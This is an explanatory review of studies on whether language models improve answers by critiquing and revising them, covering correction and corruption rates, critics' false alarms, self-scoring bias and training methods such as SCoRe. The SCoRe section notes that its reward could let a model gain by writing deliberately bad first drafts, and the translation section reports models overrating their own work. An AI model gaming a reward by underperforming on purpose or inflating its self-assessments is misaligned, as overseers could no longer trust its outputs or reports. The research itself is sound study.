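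Accuracy cannot peak in this way if all questions share the same constant correction and corruption rates, because it then moves in only one direction. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tests up to three rounds on six benchmarks. When each revision replaced the previous answer, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy peaked after the second round and dipped slightly after the third, while Qwen3-4B's continued to rise. The dip is small enough to be chance, but a mixture of easy and hard questions would also produce it.

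### The same two models with their roles swapped

Yang and colleagues treated the correction and corruption rates as measures of a model's inherent abilities. An experiment by Reitich suggests that the rates depend at least as much on what is in the model's prompt. One model wrote a worked solution to each of 500 arithmetic problems. A second model solved the same problems both unaided and with those solutions in its prompt, without being asked to criticise anything. Its unaided answers served as the drafts.

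| | Llama 3.2 sees Mistral's solutions | Mistral sees Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 263 of 327 (80.4%) |
| Right answers made wrong | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) |
| Accuracy after | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Swapping the roles turned a loss of 16.4 points into a gain of 50.6. In the arrangement that lost points, Llama 3.2 lost 114 right answers and had only 81 wrong ones to fix, so even correcting all 81 would have left a net loss.

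Both the baseline and the rates changed, and either change alone would have produced a gain. A model that started at 34.6% would have gained about 16 points with the rates from the losing direction, and one that started at 83.8% would have gained about 8 points with the rates from the winning direction.

The large gain is less impressive because Llama 3.2 scored 83.8% on its own, and using its answers directly would have worked nearly as well as having Mistral solve the problems again. Extra material in the prompt can change the correction and corruption rates even when the reviser stays the same, as Reitich found with computer programs. Prompt wording and training also change them.

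### Using measured rates on new problems

Reitich then tested whether rates measured on some problems could predict accuracy on others. The arithmetic problems came in five depths, depending on how many layers of calculation were nested inside one another. Reitich generated three batches, measured the rates on two and predicted the results for the third.

For Mistral with Llama 3.2's solutions, a single pair of rates predicted overall accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points when all five depths were equally common. The average error rose to 7.1 points when the test problems all had the same depth, because errors at different depths no longer cancelled out. Measuring separate rates for each depth cut the error to 3.8 points.

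Rough predictions can still be good enough for deciding whether to revise. For Llama 3.2 with Mistral's solutions, the rates predicted a loss at every depth. A rule that skipped revision whenever the rates predicted a loss would have avoided an average drop of 20 points.

Real questions do not come with a depth label, so on GSM8K Reitich tried six features of the wording instead. In this test, Qwen 2.5 chose between two answers by Llama 3.2, the first of which counted as the draft. The number of sentences separated the questions best:

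| Length of question | Baseline | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 sentences | 77.7% | 14.1% | 0.7% | +2.6 points |
| 6–13 sentences | 53.7% | 4.0% | 7.5% | −2.2 points |

The longest questions had the lowest baseline accuracy, and so the most room for improvement, but they were the only group whose accuracy fell. A model may struggle to recognise better answers to the questions it often gets wrong. The evidence for this is weak, since the group had 134 questions and its loss amounts to three answers. Reitich also chose sentence count after seeing the results for all six features.

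The many-round formula also assumes that a system's next step depends only on whether the current answer is right, not on how the system reached it. To test this, Reitich added a third model and some pairs of linear equations to the arithmetic experiment. Mistral answered each problem, then answered it again after being shown Llama 3.2's solution. Qwen 2.5 then checked the result and replaced any answer it judged wrong. Reitich measured the rates for each step and combined them to predict the outcome of the two steps together.

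Within a batch, the combined rates agreed fairly well with the direct measurements on average, although one probability was off by 13 percentage points. Predictions for a new batch were less reliable. A single set of combined rates overestimated final accuracy by 12.1 points on the linear equations and 10.7 points on the deepest arithmetic problems. Separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points. An error of six points after two steps is already larger than the gap between the projected limits for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, so those limits can't be used to predict which model would end up ahead.

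## Why models find fault with correct answers

A critic can go wrong in two ways: by raising a false alarm about a correct answer, or by missing an error in a wrong one. To measure both, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle whose solutions a program can check:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24.
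- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network, using a fixed number of colours, so that no two connected points match.
- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that rearranges some blocks into a required layout.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of planning problem with the names disguised, so that a move might have a name like "succumb".

Each puzzle has a great many possible answers, so ruling out a few wrong ones barely helps, as it would on a multiple-choice question.

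Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 critique and revise its own solutions until it approved one, as in Self-Refine but with up to 15 rounds. They ran this loop on 100 puzzles of each kind and separately measured GPT-4's error rates as a critic.

| Puzzle | Correct solutions rejected (false alarms) | Wrong solutions approved (missed errors) | Draft accuracy | Accuracy after self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
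| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 5% | 3% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 16% | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 40% | 55% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% |

In graph colouring, the critic rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions. It caught most of the wrong ones, but only because it rejected almost everything. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, while rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time. The loop therefore discarded nearly all of its correct drafts and usually reached its round limit on a later, worse attempt.

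Missed errors did more of the damage in Game of 24. Of 100 drafts, about 5 are correct. At the measured rates, the critic would approve 4 of those, along with about 10 of the 95 wrong ones, and every wrong approval ends the search. Later rounds bring more chances to approve a wrong answer. (The fall from 5% to 3% is only two puzzles, though.)

Self-critique can work when both error rates are moderate and many drafts are wrong, as in Blocksworld. At the measured rates, the critic would approve about 34 of the 40 correct drafts and send 49 of the 60 wrong ones back for another try. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the critic's reported overall accuracy is 71.8%, while its two error rates imply 82.4%.

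### What the false alarms contained

In graph colouring, GPT-4's critiques often cited connections that did not exist. In the planning puzzles, the critic often misjudged whether a move's conditions had been met. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly and still gave the wrong verdict. When all the expressions equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but approved only 79.1%.

Small checking errors cause frequent false alarms when an answer has to pass many checks. In graph colouring, an answer is correct only if every two connected nodes have different colours, so a critic that imagines a single clash will reject a correct answer. Suppose a graph has 30 connections and the critic mistakes a sound one for a clash 5% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, it will reject 79% of correct colourings. The same mistakes make the critic look good at catching errors, because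 it can reject a wrong colouring over an imagined clash while missing the real one.

The best clue to why models find fault with correct answers comes from the two versions of Blocksworld. Disguising the names leaves the logic of the puzzle unchanged, yet it raised GPT-4's false alarm rate from 15.5% to 97.1%. The new names would hardly affect a critic that followed a general checking procedure, so GPT-4 seems to have relied on its familiarity with blocks and tables.

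This fits the view of Stechly and colleagues that people expect too much of self-critique because of an argument from computer science. For many problems, including graph colouring, an algorithm can check a solution far more easily than it can find one. The same need not be true of a model whose answers come from something closer to approximate recall.

### Replacing the critic with a program

Stechly and colleagues then had programs check GPT-4's solutions, using a maths library for Game of 24, a short loop over the connections for graph colouring, and a plan validator for the other two. Unlike oracle labels, these programs do not require the correct answer in advance, so they can also work outside a test.

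In some runs, the program gave only a verdict, and in others it also named the first error. In other runs, GPT-4 received no critique and answered the original question again until the program approved an answer. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Puzzle | GPT-4 as critic | Program, verdict only | Program, first error named | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
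| Game of 24 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

GPT-4 wrote the solutions in every case, so the bad verdicts had lowered its scores. More attempts alone were not enough. When the researchers took the most common of 15 answers, without a program to check them, the scores were 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, close to those of a single draft.

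Stechly and colleagues conclude that a reliable verdict matters much more than the content of the critique, and this is true of three of the puzzles. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the score from 25 fresh attempts, so GPT-4 could use an accurate critique on a task it could do reasonably well.

### Whether judging is easier than answering

The puzzles are unusual problems, and a critic might do better on familiar ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-[In]Correct*, compared judging with answering on maths problems, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and general instructions. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then chose the best of them. The researchers subtracted the average score of a randomly picked answer from the average score of the model's choice, so a difference of zero means the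 model chose no better than chance.

In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's choices were not significantly better than random. Adding worked examples or asking the model to reason first did not change this. The strongest models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, did slightly better than chance on nearly every task, which suggests judgement improves with general ability.

The test may understate how well models judge answers, because a model's choice can't affect the score when all its answers to a question agree. Choosing among answers also differs from finding faults in one. Still, a model that cannot pick out its own correct answers is likely to reject some of them when it critiques them.

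More recent models still make both kinds of mistake. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on maths, science and commonsense questions. The models missed 24.3% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged 25.1% of correct ones.

Few of those false alarms turned a correct answer wrong. After rejecting a solution, the model had to name the first faulty step, and it kept the solution if it could not find one. Only 3.9% of the originally correct answers ended up wrong, while 10.8% of the wrong ones ended up correct. At those rates, revision raises accuracy as long as fewer than about 73% of the original answers are correct.

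The false alarm rate rose steeply over successive rounds, and Samanta and colleagues describe the models as increasingly unable to recognise correct answers. But the loop itself would produce much of this rise. A correct answer leaves the loop once the critic approves it, so the correct answers that remain include those the critic has already rejected, and it will probably reject many of them again.

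### How the prompt shifts the verdict

The 2023 prompt "find problems with your answer" led models to replace many correct answers with wrong ones, and Yang and colleagues found that much milder wording has a similar effect. They gave Llama3-8B three revision prompts. In the first, they only repeated the question. In the second, they told the model that its answer was probably correct and asked it to refine that answer. The third was critical only in tone: "Are you sure? Please reconsider and answer the question again."

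Averaged over three benchmarks, the model kept 90.9% of its correct answers when asked the question again but only 67.8% with the critical prompt. With the critical prompt, it also corrected more of its wrong answers, 48.7% compared with 29.3%. With the reassuring prompt, it kept more of its correct answers (96.2%) but corrected fewer of its wrong ones (14.6%) than when asked again.

These results could mean that the critical prompt makes the model better at spotting errors, or only that it makes the model more likely to change any answer. The yes-or-no questions of BoolQ help separate these explanations, because changing a wrong answer there always corrects it. One measure of judgement is an odds ratio, calculated as the odds that the model keeps a correct answer multiplied by the odds that it corrects a wrong one. The ratio is 1 for a model that changes its answers at random, however often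 it changes them. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Prompt (BoolQ) | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Odds ratio | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely to be correct" | 96.1% | 8.9% | 2.4 | +0.9 points |
| Question asked again | 86.0% | 29.8% | 2.6 | +2.5 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 54.6% | 62.3% | 2.0 | −4.8 points |

The odds ratio hardly changed, so the prompts mostly affected how readily the model switched its answer. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, or got slightly worse with the critical prompt.

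Worked examples had the same kind of effect. Yang and colleagues showed the model four conversations in which a speaker either kept a correct answer or corrected a wrong one. When more of the examples showed corrections, the model corrected more wrong answers but also changed more correct answers to wrong ones. With two examples of each kind, it behaved much as it did without examples.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

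Models can find too much fault with their own answers or too little, so a less critical prompt would not solve the problem. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate sentences, score their own translations and revise them over ten rounds. A perfect translation scored 0 and the worst possible scored −25. The researchers defined self-bias as the average amount by which a model's score exceeded the true score.

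A human annotator supplied the true scores for translations from Yoruba into English. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its final versions by 14.6. Gemini overrated its first translations by 9.6 points and its final versions by 17.6. Neither model's translations had measurably improved. In one example, GPT-4 gave its second revision a perfect 0, while the annotator gave it −11, the same score it gave the first draft. The human scores came from a single annotator and 50 examples, but an automatic measure of translation quality showed the same pattern.

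Selection explains part of this growth. The system accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. When the scores are unreliable, this rule favours the versions the model overrates most. Xu and colleagues found the same effect without any revision. Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points, but overrated the one it scored highest out of 32 by 20.9 points.

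Style also affects how models judge answers. GPT-4 and Gemini scored another system's translations too harshly. They scored the translations more generously after rewriting them in their own words, even though the rewrites were worse.

A model may also miss its own mistakes because it finds them plausible. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model judged wrong answers it had not written. It changed 99% of the answers unrelated to the question and 93% of the easy ones, but only 75% of the hard ones. Samanta and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having models answer questions about the facts in a solution without seeing the solution. This raised the share of errors they caught from 55% to 59%, with no more false alarms. The gain is small, so seeing the answer accounts for only a little of the leniency.

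The same model can reject correct answers and approve flawed ones if it judges poorly and something else determines which way it errs. Telling it to reconsider pushes it towards rejecting answers, while asking it to score its own prose seems to push it towards approval. Changing the prompt can then reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, but reducing both requires better judgement.

### Training on correct and incorrect drafts

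Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model a question and teaches it the correct answer. Yang and colleagues added a draft answer to the question. The model learns to repeat the draft if it is correct and to replace it with the correct answer if it is wrong. Existing training data is enough to make both kinds of example.

Training on only one kind went badly. After learning only from wrong drafts, Llama 2 7B corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers on BoolQ but kept just 1.3% of its correct ones. Its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%, almost exactly what it would have scored by reversing every answer. It had learned that drafts are wrong. Training on a mixture worked much better:

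| Benchmark | Training | Draft accuracy | Revised accuracy | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | Ordinary | 39.3% | 40.3% | 75.2% | 17.7% |
| GSM8K (maths) | Mixed drafts | 36.0% | 44.2% | 89.9% | 18.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Ordinary | 48.6% | 48.9% | 70.3% | 28.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Mixed drafts | 51.2% | 55.5% | 85.5% | 24.0% |
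| BoolQ (yes or no) | Ordinary | 63.6% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 42.8% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | Mixed drafts | 62.4% | 74.0% | 83.7% | 57.8% |

On BoolQ, both rates improved substantially, and the odds ratio rose from 2.3 to 7.0, which none of the prompts achieved. The correction rate barely moved on GSM8K and fell on MMLU, so most of the benefit on those two benchmarks came from keeping correct answers. The best mixture for BoolQ had about 40% correct drafts.

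### Rewarding a good second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found two weaknesses in training on a fixed set of corrections. As training changes a model, its mistakes start to differ from those in the examples, so the corrections it has learned no longer fit. The model may also learn to write the best first draft it can and then leave it unchanged. When the researchers added pairs of correct answers to one such data set, the model's revisions no longer turned any wrong answers right or any right answers wrong.

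Their method, SCoRe, trains a model on its own attempts in two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt while holding the drafts close to those of the original model, so that the model has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The possible rewards are:

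- right to right: 1
- wrong to right: 1 + α
- right to wrong: −α
- wrong to wrong: 0

The bonus makes changing a correct answer to a wrong one the worst outcome. Otherwise, it would get the same reward as failing to fix a wrong answer.

With the bonus, a wrong draft followed by a correct revision earns 1 + α over both attempts, while two correct attempts earn 2. If α is above 1, a model could gain by writing bad drafts on purpose. This does not seem to have happened on maths problems, since draft accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

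The published counts for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 maths problems give these rates:

| | Draft accuracy | Revised accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Untrained, Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Trained on pairs of wrong and correct answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

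SCoRe improved both rates, with revision correcting 29 answers and spoiling only 7. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. But the untrained model lost those 11.2 points with a prompt that began "There might be an error in the solution above", and it lost only 1.0 point with the Self-Refine prompts. Much of the improvement therefore came from reversing a loss that a different prompt would have largely avoided.

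The reward bonus explained only part of the gain, since revision still added 2.6 points without it. On programming problems, revision added 12.2 points after SCoRe training, up from 3.0 before it. The researchers trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may be less effective.

### Learning when to keep an answer

Some later methods train models to correct individual steps of their reasoning. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports average accuracy gains of 0.5 to 5.2 points on seven models, without help from a stronger model. It measures self-correction by the share of wrong steps that a model flags and the share of solutions that are correct when the model attempts a correction, but neither measure counts the correct steps that the model makes wrong.

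*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) has the strongest measured results since SCoRe. In its method, a model writes a draft and then argues against it in a separate context, whether or not the draft is correct. The model then judges whether the opposing answer is right and gives a final answer. The reward covers the draft, the judgment and the final answer, with equal penalties for abandoning a correct draft and for ending on a wrong answer after rejecting a correct challenge.

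Abbasloo and Cheng tested the trained models on 327 questions with challenges from 17 sources, including the models' own critiques:

| Model | Correct answers kept when the challenge was wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the challenge was right | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.3% | 84.1% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 88.9% | 53.3% | 9.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, before | 25.1% | 93.2% | 4.6 |
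| Gemma-2 9B, after | 89.5% | 55.4% | 10.6 |

After training, the models kept far more correct answers but also rejected many more valid challenges. Final accuracy still rose by 12.3 points for Qwen and 15.4 for Gemma, and the higher odds ratios suggest that the models did more than switch answers less often. When Abbasloo and Cheng biased the untrained Gemma towards its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained one, it still scored 4.4 to 7.5 points lower, so the trained model was better at choosing which answers to keep.

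Abbasloo and Cheng also trained Qwen3-8B with SCoRe. In a separate test, the SCoRe-trained model abandoned a correct answer on 12.2% of all questions, compared with 10.3% for the untrained model and 1.0% for the model trained with their own method. The test favours their method because SCoRe had not trained the model to face an opposing argument. Most of their method's improvement came from rewarding the answer given after the challenge. When they rewarded only the draft, the model abandoned a correct answer on 14.0% of questions.

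The reward never applies to the opposing argument itself, so this training doesn't discourage the model from finding fault with correct answers. The training instead improves the next step, where the model decides whether to accept the critique.

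## Revision by newer models in 2026 tests

Two studies from 2026 came to opposite conclusions about self-correction without outside help. Stav and colleagues reported in June that one round of revision improved the score in 31 of 35 combinations of model and task. Zhang reported in September that it lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations.

### Large gains on logic puzzles

Stav and colleagues tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro. (Google withdrew a preview of Gemini 3 Pro partway through, so Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it on some tasks.) The models worked on four kinds of task:

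- **Satisfiability (SAT):** 234 puzzles in which the model sets variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds.
- **BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH):** about 900 questions of 23 types, from logic puzzles to film recommendations. Some are multiple-choice and some open-ended.
- **Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):** 200 expert-level multiple-choice questions.
- **Word games:** 840 games of Wordle, Hangman and Codenames.

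Revision raised the five models' average score on every benchmark. The largest gains were on SAT, where Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

No model changed more than 2.1% of all its SAT answers from right to wrong, and two changed none. GPT-4 did far worse on graph colouring, which requires similar checking, rejecting 96% of correct solutions. One of the SAT puzzles has 40 clauses to check, so the newer models evidently reported very few nonexistent faults.

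Some of the gain may have come from a change in instructions. Stav and colleagues first told the model to analyse the formula and give an answer, then told it in the revision prompt to check the clauses one by one. They kept new facts about the task out of the revision prompts, but they did not report a test in which the first prompt also included the instruction to check each clause.

On other tasks, the same models lost many more correct answers. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, with the last two columns calculated from the published shares:

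| Task | Draft accuracy | Revised accuracy | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 74% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 28.8% | 31.9% | 24% | 14% |
| BBEH, multiple-choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
| HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 77% | 12% |

On the multiple-choice BBEH questions, Haiku changed 53 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 51 wrong ones. The 53 newly wrong answers were 13.25% of all its answers on those questions, the largest such share in the study.

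On HLE, Haiku's revisions turned 17 of its 22 correct answers wrong but corrected 22 of the 178 wrong ones, for a net gain of five answers that could easily be due to chance. Its revised answer was right 23% of the time after a correct draft and 12% of the time after a wrong one, so it was nearly answering the question from scratch. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes self-revision in general the same way. In its matched comparison on objective tasks, people's revisions of their own answers added information about the correct answer, but models' revisions did not.

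The wording of the HLE prompt probably led the models to lose more correct answers. The critic's instructions were to identify flaws, with no mention that there might be none, whereas the BBEH prompt included an instruction to write "No errors found" if the answer was sound. All five models lost a larger share of their correct answers on HLE than on BBEH, although the HLE questions are also harder.

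To see which tasks suited revision, Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how much reasoning each of the 23 types of BBEH question needed and how easy its answers were to check. Revision helped more on types that needed more reasoning (a correlation of 0.54) and on types whose answers were easier to check (0.65). Average accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, which require working out who owns what from a list of clues, and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations. Rechecking a chain of deductions can uncover a mistake, but a judgement about which film someone would like offers much less to check.

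Gains on the word games were smaller and less certain. Mistral Large's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though the model changed 0.0% of its guesses, so differences of that size can arise without any revision.

In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three of six words. The partner earns a point for each right word and loses one for each wrong word. Although the prompt told it to accept a good clue unchanged, Haiku replaced its first clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also changed most of its clues (85%), but its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

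### Results for 29 open models

Zhang tested 29 open models on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, GSM8K's maths problems and Corr2Cause's questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The results cover 82 of the 87 pairs of model and dataset.

| Task | Range of draft accuracy | Combinations that lost accuracy | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 78–91% | 20 of 28 | 1.7 points | 60.9 points |
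| GSM8K | 10–95% | 10 of 28 | 25.5 points | 12.1 points |
| Corr2Cause | 54–85% | 9 of 26 | 27.6 points | 41.2 points |

These counts make revision look more harmful than it usually was. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 losses were smaller than one point. Devstral 2, a coding model, had the largest loss, falling from 91.4% to 30.5%. Guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the model must have either reversed many of its answers or given them in a form that the grading program could not read, which Zhang counted as wrong.

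The GSM8K results need even more caution because many of the draft scores are implausibly low. Qwen2.5-72B scored 40.9% here but 95.7% in Yang and colleagues' 2024 tests. At least one of Zhang's GSM8K runs limited answers to 256 tokens (word fragments), so some drafts may have counted as wrong only because they were cut off.

This affects the study's most striking result, the 25.5-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B. The model started with only 230 correct drafts, or 17.4% of the total, and 1,089 wrong ones. Revision turned 19.1% of the correct drafts wrong and fixed 35.0% of the wrong ones. Because so few drafts were correct, the model needed to fix only 4% of the wrong ones to break even.

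The slightly older Llama3-8B scored 71.0% on the same benchmark in the 2024 tests. If Llama-3.1-8B had started at that accuracy with the same correction and corruption rates, revision would have lowered its score by about 3.4 points. The large gain therefore depends on a weak first attempt, and some of the 381 corrections may only have added a final answer to a draft that never reached one.

Length limits also affected models that reason at length before answering. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its limit on 650 of 1,319 drafts and 546 revisions. Revision corrected 27 answers and made 31 wrong, so its score barely changed, but this is weak evidence of how it would revise finished solutions.

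### Five prompts for the same drafts

Zhang also gave 11 models five revision prompts for the same BoolQ drafts. The neutral prompt asked the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two "stay" prompts encouraged the model to keep its answer, one more strongly than the other. Two "switch" prompts encouraged it to change its answer if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness.

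All five prompts lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. With stronger encouragement to switch, the models corrected more wrong answers but spoiled even more right ones. This is expected on a benchmark where most drafts are correct, unless the models are good at identifying the wrong ones.

The "stay" prompts did worse than the neutral one, which is harder to explain because a model that keeps more of its answers should turn fewer correct ones wrong. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, so their order may be due to chance.

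### Why the two studies disagree

Baseline accuracy explains part of the disagreement. Drafts were 78% to 91% correct on BoolQ, while every model except Gemini Pro started at 42% or below on BBEH and HLE. On open-ended BBEH questions, Haiku's correction and corruption rates raised its accuracy by about three points. At a baseline of 85%, the same rates would have lowered it by about 18 points.

A low baseline can even produce a gain when a model has no ability to recognise its mistakes. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, had five frontier models choose between two plans for a research project, one from an AI agent and one that a senior researcher had corrected. The benchmark has 248 such decisions, which the researchers selected because models disagreed about them. The models then reconsidered their choices twice without feedback:

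| | Wrong choices corrected | Right choices made wrong | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | – | – | 39.2% |
| First review | 422 | 302 | 44.0% |
| Second review | 264 | 305 | 42.3% |

The first review raised accuracy by 4.8 points. But the published figures imply about 2,480 choices, which means the models changed about 31% of their right choices and only 28% of their wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because most of the first choices were wrong, and with two options, a model that starts below 50% will improve on average by switching at random.

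Baseline accuracy only partly explains how much revision helps. Revision improved SAT scores for models that started from 35% to 97%, and across the BBEH question types, baseline accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05). The type of task also matters. A model can check a SAT answer against each clause, but a BoolQ answer often depends on how the model reads a passage, and a second reading may be no better than the first.

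The prompts also differed. On SAT, the revision prompt set out a checking procedure. On GSM8K, Zhang used a cautious prompt that made the previous answer the default, which helps explain why accuracy changed by less than one point for 17 of the 28 models. Zhang tested only open models, many of them from 2024. The two studies had no task in common, so they cannot show how much each difference contributed.

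### A gate for choosing which drafts to revise

Zhang built a gate to select drafts that revision was likely to improve. It uses signs such as the model's confidence in its draft, the draft's length and format, and whether the written answer matches the model's most probable answer. A small statistical model learns from questions with known answers which signs predict helpful or harmful revisions.

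The gate's best result was with Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Revising every draft lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the drafts that the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. The gate let through 276 corrections and 106 losses. If the two sets of records describe the same run, revising every draft must have caused at least 554 losses to have lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, so the gate blocked at least 448 of them.

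Revising every draft raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy on Corr2Cause from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate, accuracy stayed at 56.1%.

That gain may not reflect better reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored 84.77% on Corr2Cause before and after revision, and Qwen3-4B's drafts had the same score. Only one of the 26 models had a higher draft score. Most likely, all three models gave the same answer, presumably "no", to nearly every question. The revision prompt told models to correct any answer that the premises did not justify, which could have pushed Qwen3-Coder towards "no" as well.

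The gate usually made much less difference than it did for Qwen2.5-7B. Its median gain over the drafts was 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.3 on Corr2Cause and 0.1 on GSM8K. Zhang also tested a procedure that chose, for each model and task, whether to keep every draft, revise every draft or use the gate. Its choice was less accurate than the drafts in 10 of the 82 combinations.

Even these results are provisional. The 82 rows come from a summary table, and Zhang could check only two of the before-and-after scores against complete records. For many of the gates, the surviving files do not show whether the training and test questions were separate. Any overlap would make the gates look better than they are.

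Some of the records also conflict. In the main table, revision raises Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 36.1%, but in an older set of results it lowers it from about 35.5% to 8.3%. Zhang discloses these problems and calls the gate results exploratory. The before-and-after counts for individual models are better evidence than the gate results, but the number of combinations that gained or lost could change with another set of runs.

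### Open-ended tasks with and without guidance

Essays and legal analyses have no single answer to match, so *RefineBench* grades responses with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria per problem. A response passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-4.1 graded the responses and agreed with human experts on 90% of a sample.

The experimenters tested 34 models under two main conditions. In the unguided condition, they told the model to continue refining its response or stop if there was nothing left to improve. In the guided condition, they told it which criteria it had missed. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed:

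| Model | First response | After five turns, unguided | After five turns, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |

Without guidance, no model gained more than 2.6 points from revision, even though the low baselines should have favoured it by leaving most responses with something to fix. To improve a response, the model still has to find what is missing.

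The guided scores do not show what a model could do with ordinary feedback. The experimenters derived most of the checklists from reference answers, and the feedback named only the criteria that the response had failed. Like an oracle label, it identified only real faults.

In another test, two models received the whole checklist but no indication of which criteria they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2%. Evidently they could find and fix many faults once they had the checklist. But the first prompt had not included it, and a model given it from the start might have written a better first response.

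Revision can also make a failing response worse without changing the pass rate. When Claude Sonnet 4 revised without guidance, its pass rate rose from 15.4% to 16.2%, but the share of individual criteria it met fell from 60.7% to 56.8%. For DeepSeek-R1, that share fell from 44.8% to 34.5%. Most of the drop came between its second and third responses, with the third failing about 43% of the criteria the second had met.

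With revision, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate on law questions rose by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0, while both gained little in maths and statistics. These results partly conflict with the idea that revision works best when answers are easy to check. However, the law set has only 142 questions, so 7.8 points is about 11 responses. Claude Sonnet 4 improved substantially through revision on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for school students, so results in one field do not establish whether revision helps a model in general.

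### Refining answers or generating more of them

Revision also uses computing power that could go to other methods. *Refining Over Resampling* combines revision with voting. A model writes eight solutions to a maths problem, refines each one four times and returns the most common final answer. The paper compares this with a vote over eight unrefined solutions, using four open models on five benchmarks. Refinement raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 39.0% to 44.6% and that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B from 13.2% to 25.7%.

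Little of the improvement came from the critiques. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with the plain vote and 58.0% with refinement. It still scored 55.6% when the experimenters removed the critique and kept the rewriting. Most of the benefit therefore came from working through the problem again, or perhaps from stating the answer in a readable form.

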